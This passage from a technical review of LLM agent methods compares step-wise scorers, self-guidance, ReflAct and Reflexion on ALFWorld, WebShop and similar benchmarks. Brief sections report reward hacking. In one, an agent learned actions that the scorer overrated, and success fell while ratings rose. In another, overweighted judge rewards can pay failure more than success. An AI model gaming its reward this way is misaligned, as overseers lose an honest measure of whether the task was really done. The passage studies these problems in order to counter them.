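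In their tests, labels from sampled continuations used 1.9 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as temporal-difference estimates in WebShop, and 2.8 times as many in BabyAI, a simple grid world. The temporal-difference scorer also guided the agent better, with 76.0% success in WebShop against 70.5%. But the continuation method in this comparison labeled a step 1 if any continuation from it succeeded, so the result doesn't show that temporal-difference estimates would beat averages like Choudhury's.

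### From scores to actions

The simplest way to use a scorer is to sample several candidate actions, score them all and carry out the best. Choudhury did this with 16 candidates at every step in ALFWorld, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the agent. Before any reinforcement learning, selection raised success from 64.9% to 67.9%, or four more tasks. After one round of reinforcement learning against the scorer, it raised success from 73.9% to 84.3%, and after three rounds from 88.1% to 91.0%. At around 12 actions per episode, the agent generated about 200 candidates for each task, whereas ReflAct needs one model call per step.

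Xi and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several partial episodes going at once. In the widest version, the agent proposes eight actions in each of eight partial episodes, and the program keeps the best eight of the 64 candidates. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, AgentPRM reached 61.0% in WebShop when the search kept two partial episodes with two proposals each, and 76.0% in the widest version. The same base model, trained on expert examples and run without search, reached 46.0%.

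The gain depends on the scorer as well as the number of attempts, because other scorers did worse with the same search. With a scorer trained on promise alone, success fell from 59.0% in a narrower search to 54.5% in the widest. With a smaller agent and a scorer trained only to predict final outcomes, success fell further, from 19.5% to 8.0%, as the search widened. A wider search is more likely to find a good action, but also more likely to find a bad one that the scorer rates highly.

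Choudhury considers beam search impractical for agents in general, since a program can't list an action's consequences in advance when the environment is unknown and partly random. Beam search also needs a separate copy of the environment for each partial episode, which is easy to provide in a simulated shop but usually impossible in a real one. Choosing among candidate actions before acting doesn't require these copies, because the agent carries out only the action it chooses.

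Neither method can choose an action that the agent never proposes. If an agent stuck at drawer 1 gives "go to the desk" a probability of 1%, the chance that it appears among 16 independent samples is 15%. A low score for opening the drawer again does not provide an alternative. *ARCO* (2026) makes a related criticism, that numerical scores don't explain why a step is good or bad. It trains a model to write criteria for each step as well as score it.

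### When the scorer is wrong

Scorers can fail badly in environments they were not trained on. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared predicted progress with actual progress, using a distance that is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 for no correlation. A scorer trained in ALFWorld had a distance of 0.212 there, but 0.542 in ScienceWorld and 0.618 in WebShop. A baseline that assumes steady progress did better in both new environments, at 0.508 and 0.535. The scorer trained in WebShop had a distance of 0.707 in ALFWorld, so its predictions there had almost no correlation with actual progress.

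Training on all five environments in the study reduced the average distance to 0.282, but this doesn't help in a sixth environment. Shen and colleagues propose a method that needs no such training. A language model turns each observation into a list of objects and their properties, such as a mug and its location, and a program measures how closely the list matches the goal. This gave an average distance of 0.297. When they used the method to rank a ReAct agent's candidate actions, success rose from 34.3% to 56.0% in ALFWorld and from 22.6% to 35.0% in ScienceWorld. Much like ReflAct, the method compares the current state with the goal, but a program makes the comparison and outputs a number.

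Developers can also prompt a general-purpose model to judge steps without training it to do so. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) does this, citing evidence from mathematics that trained scorers do worse than prompted models on unfamiliar problems. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models as judges on 8,509 steps that people had labelled as helpful, neutral or harmful. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly, but correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any, in only 65.8% of episodes.

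Fan and colleagues closely examined the errors of two of the models acting as judges. Both called steps helpful too often and had the most trouble with neutral ones. This is a problem for an agent searching a house, where opening a drawer that turns out to be empty is reasonable exploration but opening it again is a mistake. The judges could also see the whole episode. A judge working during the episode would have less information, because the value of an exploratory step often becomes clear only later.

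Repetition may be one of the easier faults to detect. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested models as judges of 292 finished episodes by web agents. The models' F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, were 84% to 90% for needless repetition. The general-purpose language models among them scored only 27% to 34% for unintended side effects.

A scorer that starts out accurate can become misleading when an agent trains against it. In one of Choudhury's runs, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% while the scorer's ratings kept rising, because the agent had learned to produce actions that the scorer overrated. Training several scorers on different parts of the data did not expose the problem, since all their ratings rose together. To counter this, Choudhury retrains the scorer on the agent's latest behaviour after each round and keeps the agent close to its previous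 version. When data are scarce, Choudhury also mixes in estimates based on an older, reasonably competent agent, which made training steadier.

All of this assumes that somebody can collect enough episodes to make labels in the first place. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, note that developers can't sample continuations freely once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file. Their answer is to take scores from a model that has already been through reinforcement learning, by comparing it with an earlier version of itself:

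A(c, a) = β log[π(a | c)/π₀(a | c)],

where π is the trained model, π₀ the earlier version and β a constant. An action that training made more likely gets a positive score. Oh and colleagues prove that this equals the action's progress if the training reached its optimum, with progress defined to include a penalty for departing from π₀. They concede that this is hard to check for published models.

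In WebShop with Qwen3.5-9B, the method picked a successful episode from eight attempts 42.0% of the time, while the average attempt succeeded 26.4% of the time. But the episodes were already finished when the method chose among them, so this test doesn't show how well the scores would guide an agent that still has to decide what to do next.

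## Which approach does better on the same tasks?

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They ran Reflexion and two step-wise methods, ReflAct and their own self-guidance, on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, using three small open models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B). In ReflAct, the agent relates its state to its goal before acting.

With all three models, self-guidance beat Reflexion in ALFWorld, while Reflexion had the higher success rate in ScienceWorld and WebShop. But Reflexion gets more than one attempt at each task, and the paper doesn't state how many.

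### How self-guidance works

At each step, the program calls the same model twice. The model first labels the latest step and gives a reason, then uses that assessment to choose an action. In the notation used earlier for ReAct, the agent draws an assessment zₜ from π(zₜ | cₜ) and then an action from π(aₜ | cₜ, zₜ). Like a ReflAct reflection, the assessment adds no new facts about the environment.

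Under the prompt, the model should label a step negative if it wasted effort, undid progress, contradicted something or left the agent stuck. If the agent has just opened the empty drawer 1 for the second time, it should label that step negative and give a reason such as "this drawer was already empty". It reads this before it can open the drawer a third time. ReflAct has no explicit check like this on the last action. The definition of a positive step is harder to apply because it includes gathering information that the agent uses later, and nobody can know that when the model labels the step.

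The environments also differ in how much help the agent gets in choosing an action and in how long an episode can last. The ALFWorld prompt lists every permitted action. ScienceWorld can permit more than 100 actions at once, so its prompt gives only templates, such as "open" followed by an object. The WebShop prompt lists the available actions but includes only the acting model's most recent observations. Episodes last up to 50 steps in ALFWorld, 30 in ScienceWorld and 15 in WebShop.

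### Success rates without training

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each method solved before any reinforcement learning.

| Environment | Model | ReAct | Reflexion | ReflAct | Self-guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-1.7B | 10.2 | 16.4 | 12.9 | 21.1 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-4B | 20.3 | 37.1 | 38.6 | 58.6 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2 | 45.0 | 47.1 | 55.5 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.9 | 12.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
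| ScienceWorld | Qwen3-4B | 9.9 | 16.4 | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1 | 21.8 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-4B | 11.3 | 24.0 | 16.0 | 17.6 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.8 | 29.0 | 10.2 | 13.3 |

The ALFWorld result supports self-guidance more than it supports step-wise feedback in general. ReflAct is also step-wise, but with Qwen3-4B it solved only two more tasks than Reflexion.

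Self-guidance's lead over Reflexion in ALFWorld is also clear only for Qwen3-4B. Judging from the percentages, Wang and colleagues tested ReAct and self-guidance on 128 tasks and the other two methods on 140, the size of ALFWorld's test set of familiar rooms. The lead is 21.5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 10.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, but with samples this small, each has a margin of error of about 12 points. For Qwen3-1.7B, the lead is 4.7 points, with a margin of error of about 9.

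The different samples do not explain the large gap. The paper gives success rates for each of the six types of ALFWorld task. Weighting these rates by Reflexion's mix of tasks gives an estimated 57.5% for self-guidance with Qwen3-4B, close to the reported 58.6%.

Reflexion's score looks oddly low, though, on tasks where Qwen3-4B had to find and place two objects. The model succeeded 4.2% of the time with Reflexion, 28% with plain ReAct and 80.0% with self-guidance. Reflexion should not do much worse than ReAct, because its first trial is normally an ordinary ReAct attempt and later trials can only add successes. Chance may explain part of the gap, since Reflexion had only 24 such tasks, but its agent may also have had a different prompt or settings. Without these tasks, self-guidance would still lead Reflexion by about 53% to 44%.

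Reflexion's lead in ScienceWorld is less certain than it looks from the success rates. With Qwen2.5-7B, it succeeded in 21.8% of episodes but averaged 10.0 out of 100. If every success had scored 100, the successes alone would have added 21.8 points to the average, so either some episodes counted as successes had low scores or some failures scored below zero.

Kim and colleagues found a bug in ScienceWorld that sometimes marked an episode as successful when the agent had made little progress, so they counted a success only when the score reached 70% of the maximum. The same bug could explain the mismatch here. Self-guidance had the higher average score with Qwen3-4B (13.1 to 10.9) and Qwen2.5-7B (11.4 to 10.0), and Reflexion led only with Qwen3-1.7B (11.8 to 5.3).

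Reflexion's lead is more convincing in WebShop, where it also had much higher average scores with the two larger models and tied with self-guidance on the smallest. Wang and colleagues suggest that self-guidance helped little there because small models know too little about the shop to judge their intermediate decisions. That may explain self-guidance's small gain, but not why Reflexion did so well in an environment where Shinn and colleagues had found its reflections useless.

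### How much could extra attempts explain?

If an agent has the same chance p of solving every task, and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With plain ReAct, Qwen3-4B solved 11.3% of the WebShop tasks. If each attempt at a task independently had that chance of success, two attempts would solve 21.3% of the tasks and three would solve 30.2%. Reflexion's 24.0% could come from retrying alone, even if the reflections didn't help. These estimates are too high, though, because tasks differ in difficulty and later attempts are mostly on the hard ones.

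Qwen3-4B would need about two attempts to match Reflexion's success rate in each of the three environments. Qwen2.5-7B would need about one attempt in ALFWorld, four in WebShop and eight in ScienceWorld, and Qwen3-1.7B would need about two, four and 15. The estimate of 15 is uncertain because it is based on a success rate of 0.9%, but retrying alone probably doesn't explain these two models' ScienceWorld results. The reflections may have helped, or the faulty success flag or a difference in prompts may have inflated the figures.

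Reflexion also had more information, because it uses the verdict on each episode, whereas self-guidance uses only what the agent sees while acting.

Self-guidance also has an advantage over ReAct because it makes two model calls per step instead of one. In ALFWorld, a full 50-step episode with self-guidance takes 100 calls, while two 50-step Reflexion trials with one reflection between them take 101. A comparison using about the same number of calls would therefore give Reflexion two trials.

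The formula gives an upper limit on how many tasks plain ReAct could solve with the same call budget. With Qwen3-4B in ALFWorld, two attempts would solve at most about 37% of tasks, well below the 58.6% for self-guidance, so that gain is unlikely to come from the extra calls alone. With Qwen2.5-7B, two attempts could reach 67%, compared with 55.5% for self-guidance. In WebShop, the upper limit for two attempts is above the self-guidance result for all three models. A second attempt may be the better use of the calls when an agent can start again and learn whether it succeeded.

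Results from other models show how much Reflexion's score depends on the number of trials. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave Reflexion two attempts. With Qwen3-8B, success in ALFWorld rose from 62.9% for the base model to 76.0%, and with Qwen3-14B from 69.3% to 76.7%. The gains in ScienceWorld were 2.2 and 5.6 points, respectively. The paper did not test an agent that tried twice without reflecting, so these figures do not show how much of the gain came from the reflection.

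Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) include that control in *VRL-Bench*. They gave Reflexion and an agent without memory the same first attempt at each task and, if it failed, up to five more, with the same limit on actions per attempt. In WebShop, Reflexion did better than plain retrying with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (51% vs. 45%) and GPT-5.4 nano (55% vs. 39%), but worse with GLM-4.7-FlashX (46% vs. 50%). In MiniWoB, a set of small web-page tasks, Reflexion's differences from plain retrying were +1.6, +3.4 and −1.3 points for the same models, in the same order. The comparison matched only attempts and actions, not model calls or tokens, and Reflexion needs extra calls to write its reflections.

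GPT-5.4 nano's 16-point gain in WebShop (95% interval 8 to 25 points) is good evidence that reflection can help there. It also suggests that Shinn and colleagues failed in WebShop at least partly because of the model they used.

Bai and colleagues also repeated Reflexion's original experiments with GPT-4o-mini. In ALFWorld, the agent solved 76 of 134 tasks on the first attempt. After six attempts, plain retrying had solved 100 and Reflexion 102. Reflexion solved 15 tasks that plain retrying missed, and plain retrying solved 13 that Reflexion missed. Nearly all of Reflexion's improvement over a single attempt could therefore have come from trying again.

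Their results on HotPotQA differ from those of Shinn and colleagues, whose baseline agents never solved a question they had first got wrong. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 36% to 50% over five attempts without any memory, and reached 49% with reflections. Whether retrying alone helps evidently depends on the model and setup, so each study of reflection needs to measure it.

A fair comparison also has to account for how much text the model generates. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared methods on mathematics problems with small Qwen2.5 models, using the same number of tokens for each method. The baseline sampled several independent answers and kept the most common one. Self-Refine had the model criticise and rewrite its answer. At 7 billion parameters, both Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried did significantly worse than the baseline, by 3.6 to 10.1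 points.

In these tests, the models got no outside feedback on whether their answers were correct. In the ordinary version of Reflexion, the smallest model judged all its answers correct, so it never retried. These results don't carry over directly to agents, which usually get observations from the environment and can't repeat an action such as a purchase several times and take a majority vote. But they show that improving on one short attempt is weak evidence for a method that generates several times as much text.

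### Other direct comparisons

Kim and colleagues added Reflexion to a ReAct agent and gave it three trials in ALFWorld and Jericho, a collection of text adventure games. It still performed worse than ReflAct did on its first attempt. Because Reflexion had more attempts, this is fairly strong evidence for step-wise reflection with the models they tested.

The two approaches can also work together. When Kim and colleagues added Reflexion to a ReflAct agent using GPT-4o, success in ALFWorld rose from 93.3% to 94.8%. That is only two more tasks, but few were left to solve. *ReflexGrad* (2025) reports a larger gain in ALFWorld from feedback at each step alone than from Reflexion alone, though the feedback required more model calls.

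The result was very different with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In *MetaAct*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran both methods with this model, allowing Reflexion up to three trials. Their fourth environment, TextCraft, is a text game about crafting items. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Environment | Tasks | ReAct | Reflexion | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 134 | 85.1 | 95.5 | 71.6 |
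| ScienceWorld | 60 | 5.0 | 21.7 | 13.3 |
| TextCraft | 60 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 78.3 |
| WebShop | 100 | 12.0 | 21.0 | 6.0 |

Extra attempts could account for some of Reflexion's advantage. If ReflAct had also had three independent attempts, the formula above gives upper limits of 98% in ALFWorld, 35% in ScienceWorld and 17% in WebShop. At those limits, ReflAct would beat Reflexion in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and Reflexion would lead in WebShop by four tasks in 100.

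ReflAct and ReAct each had one attempt, so extra attempts can't explain why ReflAct did worse in ALFWorld and WebShop. In the ALFWorld tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o also scored 85.1% with ReAct, but it did better with ReflAct.

The prompt may suit some models and not others. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, an agent that wrote no thoughts solved 18% of the WebShop tasks, more than either ReAct or ReflAct. They gave all the methods the same basic planner prompt, which may also have changed how ReflAct worked. A ranking of the two approaches from one model and one implementation is therefore a poor guide to how another agent will perform.

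An experiment in *Learning from Trials and Errors (2026)* comes closer to isolating the effect of timing. In simulated household tasks, such as packing objects into a container, a model wrote an assessment of the immediate result after each action. At milestones, such as leaving a room or failing repeatedly, the same model reassessed the earlier actions in light of what had happened since. The system then used one kind of assessment or the other to update the agent's weights during the episode.

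Training on the later assessments gave a 33.7% success rate, while training on the immediate ones gave 15.6% and took about four times as much computation. According to the paper, the success rates differ because an action can look fine at first and cause trouble later. For example, an agent might put a small object in an accessible compartment, then discover that a larger object would fit nowhere else.

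The model was the same in both conditions, which makes this a better test of hindsight than most. But the system also updated the weights less often when it used hindsight, so training differed in frequency as well as timing. The result favours waiting for more evidence before judging an action, but it does not show that an agent should wait for the whole attempt to fail, because the agent received feedback before the end of the episode in both conditions.

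### Training on the agent's own assessments

Wang and colleagues also used self-guidance as a reward in reinforcement learning. Their baseline was GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It runs several episodes of the same task and reinforces the ones that do better than the group average. If episode i earns reward Rᵢ, its relative advantage is

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/(σ + ε),

where μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every episode in the group fails, all the rewards are the same and the agent learns nothing from them, even if one nearly succeeded and another spent 50 steps opening the same drawer.

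Self-guidance can separate those two failures. The program adds up the label rewards of +0.1, 0 or −0.1 and combines them with the environment's reward:

R = R_env + λ Σ rₜ,

where R_env is the environment's reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, rₜ is the reward for step t, and λ controls how much the agent's own labels count.

The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of ordinary GRPO and two versions of the method. In both versions, the agent reads its assessments while acting, but it earns a reward from them only in the second.

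| Environment | Model | GRPO | Guidance only | Guidance and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-1.7B | 72.7 | 81.3 | 89.8 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 91.4 | 96.9 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.6 | 92.2 | 95.3 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6 | 49.3 | 52.1 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen3-4B | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.0 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 32.0 | 49.2 | 56.3 |
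| WebShop | Qwen3-4B | 71.9 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6 | 76.6 | 80.5 |

Reinforcement learning made a much bigger difference than the choice of prompting method. In WebShop, Qwen3-4B solved 11.3% of tasks with ReAct and 24.0% with Reflexion, but 71.9% after training with ordinary GRPO. Self-guidance improved on GRPO in every case. Most of the gain came from the assessments the agent read while acting, and the reward added another 0.8 to 8.5 points. Wang and colleagues did not train a Reflexion agent, so these results don't show whether reflection after an episode would have worked as well in training.

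Performance depended heavily on when the reward was introduced. The full method gave no reward for the agent's labels during the first 40 training updates. It then raised λ from 0 to 1 over ten updates, kept it there for 20, and lowered it back to 0 over the next ten. With Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, this schedule reached 56.3%, compared with 49.2% for guidance without the reward and 39.7% with the full reward from the start. Starting the reward after 15 or 25 updates was also worse than waiting for 40.

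Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor judgement early in training. If an untrained agent labels a useless search as positive, the reward makes the agent more likely to repeat that search. To test whether judgement improved with training, they fixed the acting model at update 40 and gave it assessments from different stages of training. It solved 18% of the WebShop tasks with assessments from update 10, 25% with those from update 40 and 27% with those from update 80. This improvement supports the decision to wait.

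If a judge's rewards count for too much, an agent can earn more by failing than by succeeding, even when the judge is capable. With λ at 1, an agent that fails after 50 steps, with 30 labelled positive and 20 neutral, earns 3.0. An agent that succeeds in ten steps, all labelled positive, earns 2.0. Lowering λ to 0 near the end makes actual success the goal again. Keeping the judge's rewards at full strength to the end gave 53.2% instead of 56.3%, a small loss in the expected direction.

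Training the model in advance to judge steps did not remove the need for this schedule. Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B to rate recorded ALFWorld episodes, with the larger Qwen3-32B grading its ratings. Its ratings improved. But in reinforcement learning, training became unstable when its ratings counted as rewards, and the gains did not last when it only guided the agent's actions. They suggest it had learned to judge a fixed set of episodes, while the agent's behaviour kept changing.

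### Did self-guidance reduce repetition?

Wang and colleagues counted errors in the failed episodes of ReAct with and without self-guidance. They identified loops by the rule described earlier. They counted an episode as redundant exploration if the agent made at least eight unnecessary return visits or examined the same object at least five times. They counted it as focusing on the wrong object if the agent examined an irrelevant object at least four times or picked up unneeded objects at least seven times. An episode could count as more than one type of error.

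The table gives the share of failed episodes with each error, in per cent, without self-guidance first.

| Error | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | 90.0 → 38.5 | 81.9 → 17.5 |
| Redundant exploration | 51.5 → 46.2 | 93.8 → 57.1 |
| Wrong object | 52.3 → 45.3 | 44.4 → 24.6 |

In ALFWorld, self-guidance mainly reduced loops. Other errors hardly changed, perhaps because an agent can more easily notice that it has opened the same drawer five times than that it is examining the wrong object. Fewer episodes failed with self-guidance, so the drop in loops is even larger as a share of all episodes. If the percentages cover all three models together, roughly 68% of all attempts failed and contained loops without self-guidance, compared with 21% with it.

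The ScienceWorld figures need more caution. The appendix describes the agents in the error analysis as untrained but reports that their success rate rose from 49.3% to 58.0%. In the main results, no untrained agent with self-guidance had a success rate above 10.4% in ScienceWorld. The 49.3% also matches the main result for Qwen3-1.7B after training with guidance. Some of the ScienceWorld episodes may therefore have come from trained agents. If so, the fall in loops would not show the effect of self-guidance alone.

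In WebShop, repeated searches became far more common among failed episodes, while hasty purchases became much rarer. Wang and colleagues suggest that negative feedback discouraged the agent from buying too soon, but the agent could not evaluate products well enough to do anything better, so it went back to searching. The agent may have been reacting to negative labels on the steps leading up to a purchase, since a purchase ends the episode and leaves no chance to react to a label on the purchase itself.

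Part of the increase may also come from longer episodes, since an agent that keeps looking until step 15 has time to run the same search three times and one that buys the wrong shoe at step 3 does not. The acting model's limited view of earlier observations may also have made repetition more likely, because an old search could drop out of its context. Whatever the cause, advice against one mistake did not prevent the agent from making another.

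Wang and colleagues did not count these errors in Reflexion's episodes or check whether its later trials repeated mistakes from earlier ones. Their study compares how often the two approaches succeed, but not how often they repeat mistakes. Reflexion had a higher success rate than self-guidance in WebShop, but it could have repeated either more or fewer searches.

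## Do agents repeat a mistake after reflecting on it?

Agents often repeat a mistake after reflecting on it, but so do agents that retry without reflecting. In the most detailed count, models that failed a second time had usually broken the same kind of rule as before, whether or not they had reflected in between. Other experiments show that reading a reflection changes an agent's actions, but most of the changed attempts still fail.

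### A test with explicit rules

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight language models to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test of trick questions. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10 cents.

A valid question had to be clearly worded and mathematically simple, with a tempting wrong answer and a single right answer. It could not copy or closely imitate a question already in the test. The models had to invent questions in half the sessions and find existing trick questions from outside the test in the other half.

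Each model wrote four questions in each of eight sessions. Three judge models checked every question, and a question failed if any judge found a broken rule. The model then had to explain the failure and write itself advice in three forms: an explanation, a list of keywords and a set of instructions. It replaced its failed questions four separate times, once with each form of advice and once with no advice.

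Of the 256 questions in the first round, 59 passed. The models replaced each of the other 197 four times, for about 788 retries. Of these, 567 failed, and in 484 of those failures (85.4%) the new question broke the same kind of rule as the old one.

That percentage excludes retries that passed. Of all retries, about 61% repeated the earlier kind of failure, 11% failed in a new way and 28% passed. A model counts as repeating its mistake even if it copied one question from the test the first time and a different one on the retry.

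Sometimes a model repeated exactly the same mistake. OpenAI's o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double in number, which is one of the test's standard questions. Its reasoning described the riddle as widely shared but not part of the test. On the retry, it justified the same choice and produced the riddle again. Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list the test's questions when asked, so the mistake need not come from a lack of knowledge. The model mentioned the rule against copying but did not check the riddle against the test's questions.

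### How much repetition would chance produce?

Two failures can match by coincidence, especially when one kind of failure is common. Suppose 85% of all failures involve copying and the other 15% involve difficult mathematics. Two failures picked at random will then be of the same kind with probability

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745.

To estimate this coincidence rate, Weatherhead and colleagues randomly shuffled the kinds of failure among the failed retries within each combination of task and form of advice, then counted how many retries still matched the original failure. Over 10,000 shuffles, an average of 74.7% of retries matched, with 95% of results between 72.1% and 77.3%. The actual rate of 85.4% is higher than expected by chance, but the excess is only about 60 of the 567 failed retries.

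Even this excess doesn't prove that the first failure influenced the second, because the shuffling mixed the results of different models. If one model tends to copy and another tends to write questions that are too hard, the same kind of failure will recur more often in the real data than in the shuffled data, even if the first attempt has no effect on the second.

A stricter baseline is how often a model repeats its own wrong answers across independent attempts at the same problem. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) measures this by drawing 24 independent answers to each problem and checking how often the wrong ones match. If an agent that has seen a wrong answer fail repeats it no more often than this baseline, the answer is simply one the agent tends to give. Only a higher rate would suggest that the earlier attempt made the error more likely.

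The retries without advice help to separate the effect of reflection from this general tendency. When these retries failed, they repeated the same kind of failure 88.8% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the three forms of advice combined. The difference favors reflection, but it is small enough to be chance. Reflection did not cause the high rate of repetition in this experiment and hardly reduced it.

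### Did reflection do more than a second chance?

The share of valid questions rose from 0.230 to 0.441 after the retries. A second chance alone could explain part of this rise. By the earlier formula for independent attempts, if p is the share valid at first, one retry of each failed question should raise it to 1 − (1 − p)², which is about 0.407 here.

| Task | First attempt | Expected with an independent retry | Observed |
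|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks | 0.230 | 0.407 | 0.441 |
| Inventing questions | 0.172 | 0.314 | 0.281 |
| Finding questions | 0.289 | 0.494 | 0.602 |

Overall, an independent retry would account for most of the improvement. When the models had to invent questions, they did slightly worse than the formula predicts. When they had to find existing ones, they did about 11 percentage points better than predicted, perhaps because knowing that a riddle had failed helped them rule it out.

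This calculation is rough. As before, the formula overestimates how well retries do, because failures come disproportionately from models that are bad at the task. But a model that has to replace only two questions may do better than one that has to write four. The observed figures also average all four kinds of retry, including the one without advice.

Assuming the models retried all 197 failed questions in every condition, the failure counts show that they fixed about 54 without advice, 69 with an explanation, 51 with keywords and 47 with instructions. The three forms of advice averaged about 56, almost the same as no advice. Explanations did significantly better than the other conditions in the pooled results, but their advantage was not significant in six of the eight models.

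Reflection also could not lower the score, because the models replaced only failed questions and the passes still counted. Even a model that wrote its replacements at random would appear to improve if one passed.

Weatherhead and colleagues also report that models marketed for extended reasoning improved less than the others, by 0.036 compared with 0.111. These figures don't fit the other results, since both are below the average improvement across all sessions, 0.211. In the paper's table of individual models, the five reasoning models improved by an average of about 0.216, as did the three others. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that reasoning models benefit either less or more from reflection than other models do.

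The judge models are another source of uncertainty. Two graduate students checked a fifth of the questions and agreed only moderately with the judges, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The students agreed with each other about as well, at 0.55, before they discussed their differences. If a judge wrongly rejects two questions for the same reason, the writer will seem to have repeated a mistake. All three judges were also among the eight models tested.

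The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow the rules better. More importantly for agents, writing a question is not a sequential task. The writer gets no response from an environment, such as "Nothing happens," to show where it went wrong.

### Learning a game over many episodes

In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) studied repeated mistakes in sequential games by comparing people with agents that save lessons between episodes. The three games were Four in a Row, a small version of Othello, and CircleCat, in which the player places walls to stop a cat from reaching the edge of the board.

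Each game has a tempting but short-sighted move. In Othello, that move is flipping as many discs as possible, which can leave the player with few moves later. In CircleCat, it is putting a wall right next to the cat while several escape routes are still open.

One of the paper's measures counts how often a player avoids these moves. Let V(s, a) be the value of action a in state s, as estimated by a search program or a scoring formula, and let g be the short-sighted move. The measure looks only at states where the best action beats g by a set margin, and gives the share of them in which the player's action satisfies

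V(s, a) > V(s, g).

Like the Error Recurrence Rate described earlier, it counts only situations in which the player could make the mistake.

The human data came from 32 participants, who each played at least 11 games, for a total of 709. The typical participant began to avoid short-sighted moves within the first ten games. In Four in a Row, all 12 players chose the best move more often in their last three games than in their first three. All nine CircleCat players got better at lengthening the cat's escape route, and ten of the 11 Othello players made better decisions in critical positions.

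The four agent designs sometimes improved for a while but tended to lose their gains. Win rates would not have shown this difference. The median player won 10% of their last ten games of Four in a Row, up from none, and showed no increase in the other two games. The agents won none of the last ten episodes analysed in any game.

Guo and colleagues examined the agents' records and describe four points at which learning breaks down.

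An agent may fail to predict what an action will do. In episode 50 of Four in a Row, one agent announced that its next piece would complete a vertical line of four, but the game continued and the agent lost. It had already saved a long document of strategic advice, but advice about winning moves doesn't help an agent that miscalculates where a piece will land.

Even when an agent can predict the immediate result, it may misjudge how good that result is. In episode 50 of Othello, an agent with only two legal moves left wrote that it should work through the possible sequences instead of relying on general principles. The plan was sensible, but the agent did not compare the sequences reliably. It later had to pass twice because it had no legal moves, and it lost 12–24.

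A third failure occurs when an agent doesn't act on sound advice. Before episode 50 of CircleCat, an agent had saved the advice to close gaps shared by several escape routes. During the game, it recognised that the cat was approaching the top edge but didn't block an exit there until the cat was one cell away. The cat escaped on its next move.

The last breakdown occurs when agents try to use past failures. After that loss, the same agent lengthened its strategy document by about a tenth. In episode 51, the cat again got within one cell of the top edge, this time with two exits open. The agent blocked one, acknowledged that the other was still open, and lost the same way. The Othello agent correctly wrote that it needed to keep legal moves available, but in its next episode it had to pass at the same two steps as before and lost 11–25.

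In its reflections, the Othello agent described the lack of moves at the end but did not reliably identify the earlier choices that had caused it. This is the credit assignment problem again. A lesson such as "keep more moves available" is correct but hard to use, because the agent has to count the moves it would have after each likely reply, then reject moves that leave it with none.

These cases illustrate a gap between stating a lesson and acting on it, but they don't show how common it is. Guo and colleagues did not count how many failures belonged to each of the four categories, and some cases could fit several. They also didn't test an agent without saved lessons, so the lessons may have helped, harmed or made no difference. The paper doesn't name the agents' models. Its main text reports 128 episodes per game, but according to the appendix, the analysis used 75.

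### When the same model makes and diagnoses the mistake

A reflection can also repeat the reasoning that caused the failure. *MAR* reports this from replicating two of the original Reflexion experiments, although Reflexion still improved the scores in both. On HotPotQA, GPT-3.5 reached 44% after five trials with Reflexion, compared with 32% for the ReAct baseline. On HumanEval, GPT-4 rose from 81.7% to 89.4%. These results were close to the originals.

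The records of failed attempts showed that the improvement stopped because some reflections restated the wrong reasoning, defended it with more flawed logic or suggested only superficial changes. In the programming tasks, the model sometimes wrote almost the same program again, with the same faulty loop or off-by-one error. *MAR* attributes these failures to using a single model to act, judge and reflect.

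The proposed remedy is to have several copies of the model act as critics after a failure, each with a role such as sceptic or logician. Each one diagnoses the problem, and they debate it for up to two rounds. Another copy then combines their views into a single reflection.

With GPT-3.5 in every role, this raised accuracy on HotPotQA from 44% to 47%, or three more questions out of 100. The gain on HumanEval was larger, from 76.4% to 82.6%, but the version with critics could make up to three attempts at each problem, while ordinary Reflexion had two.

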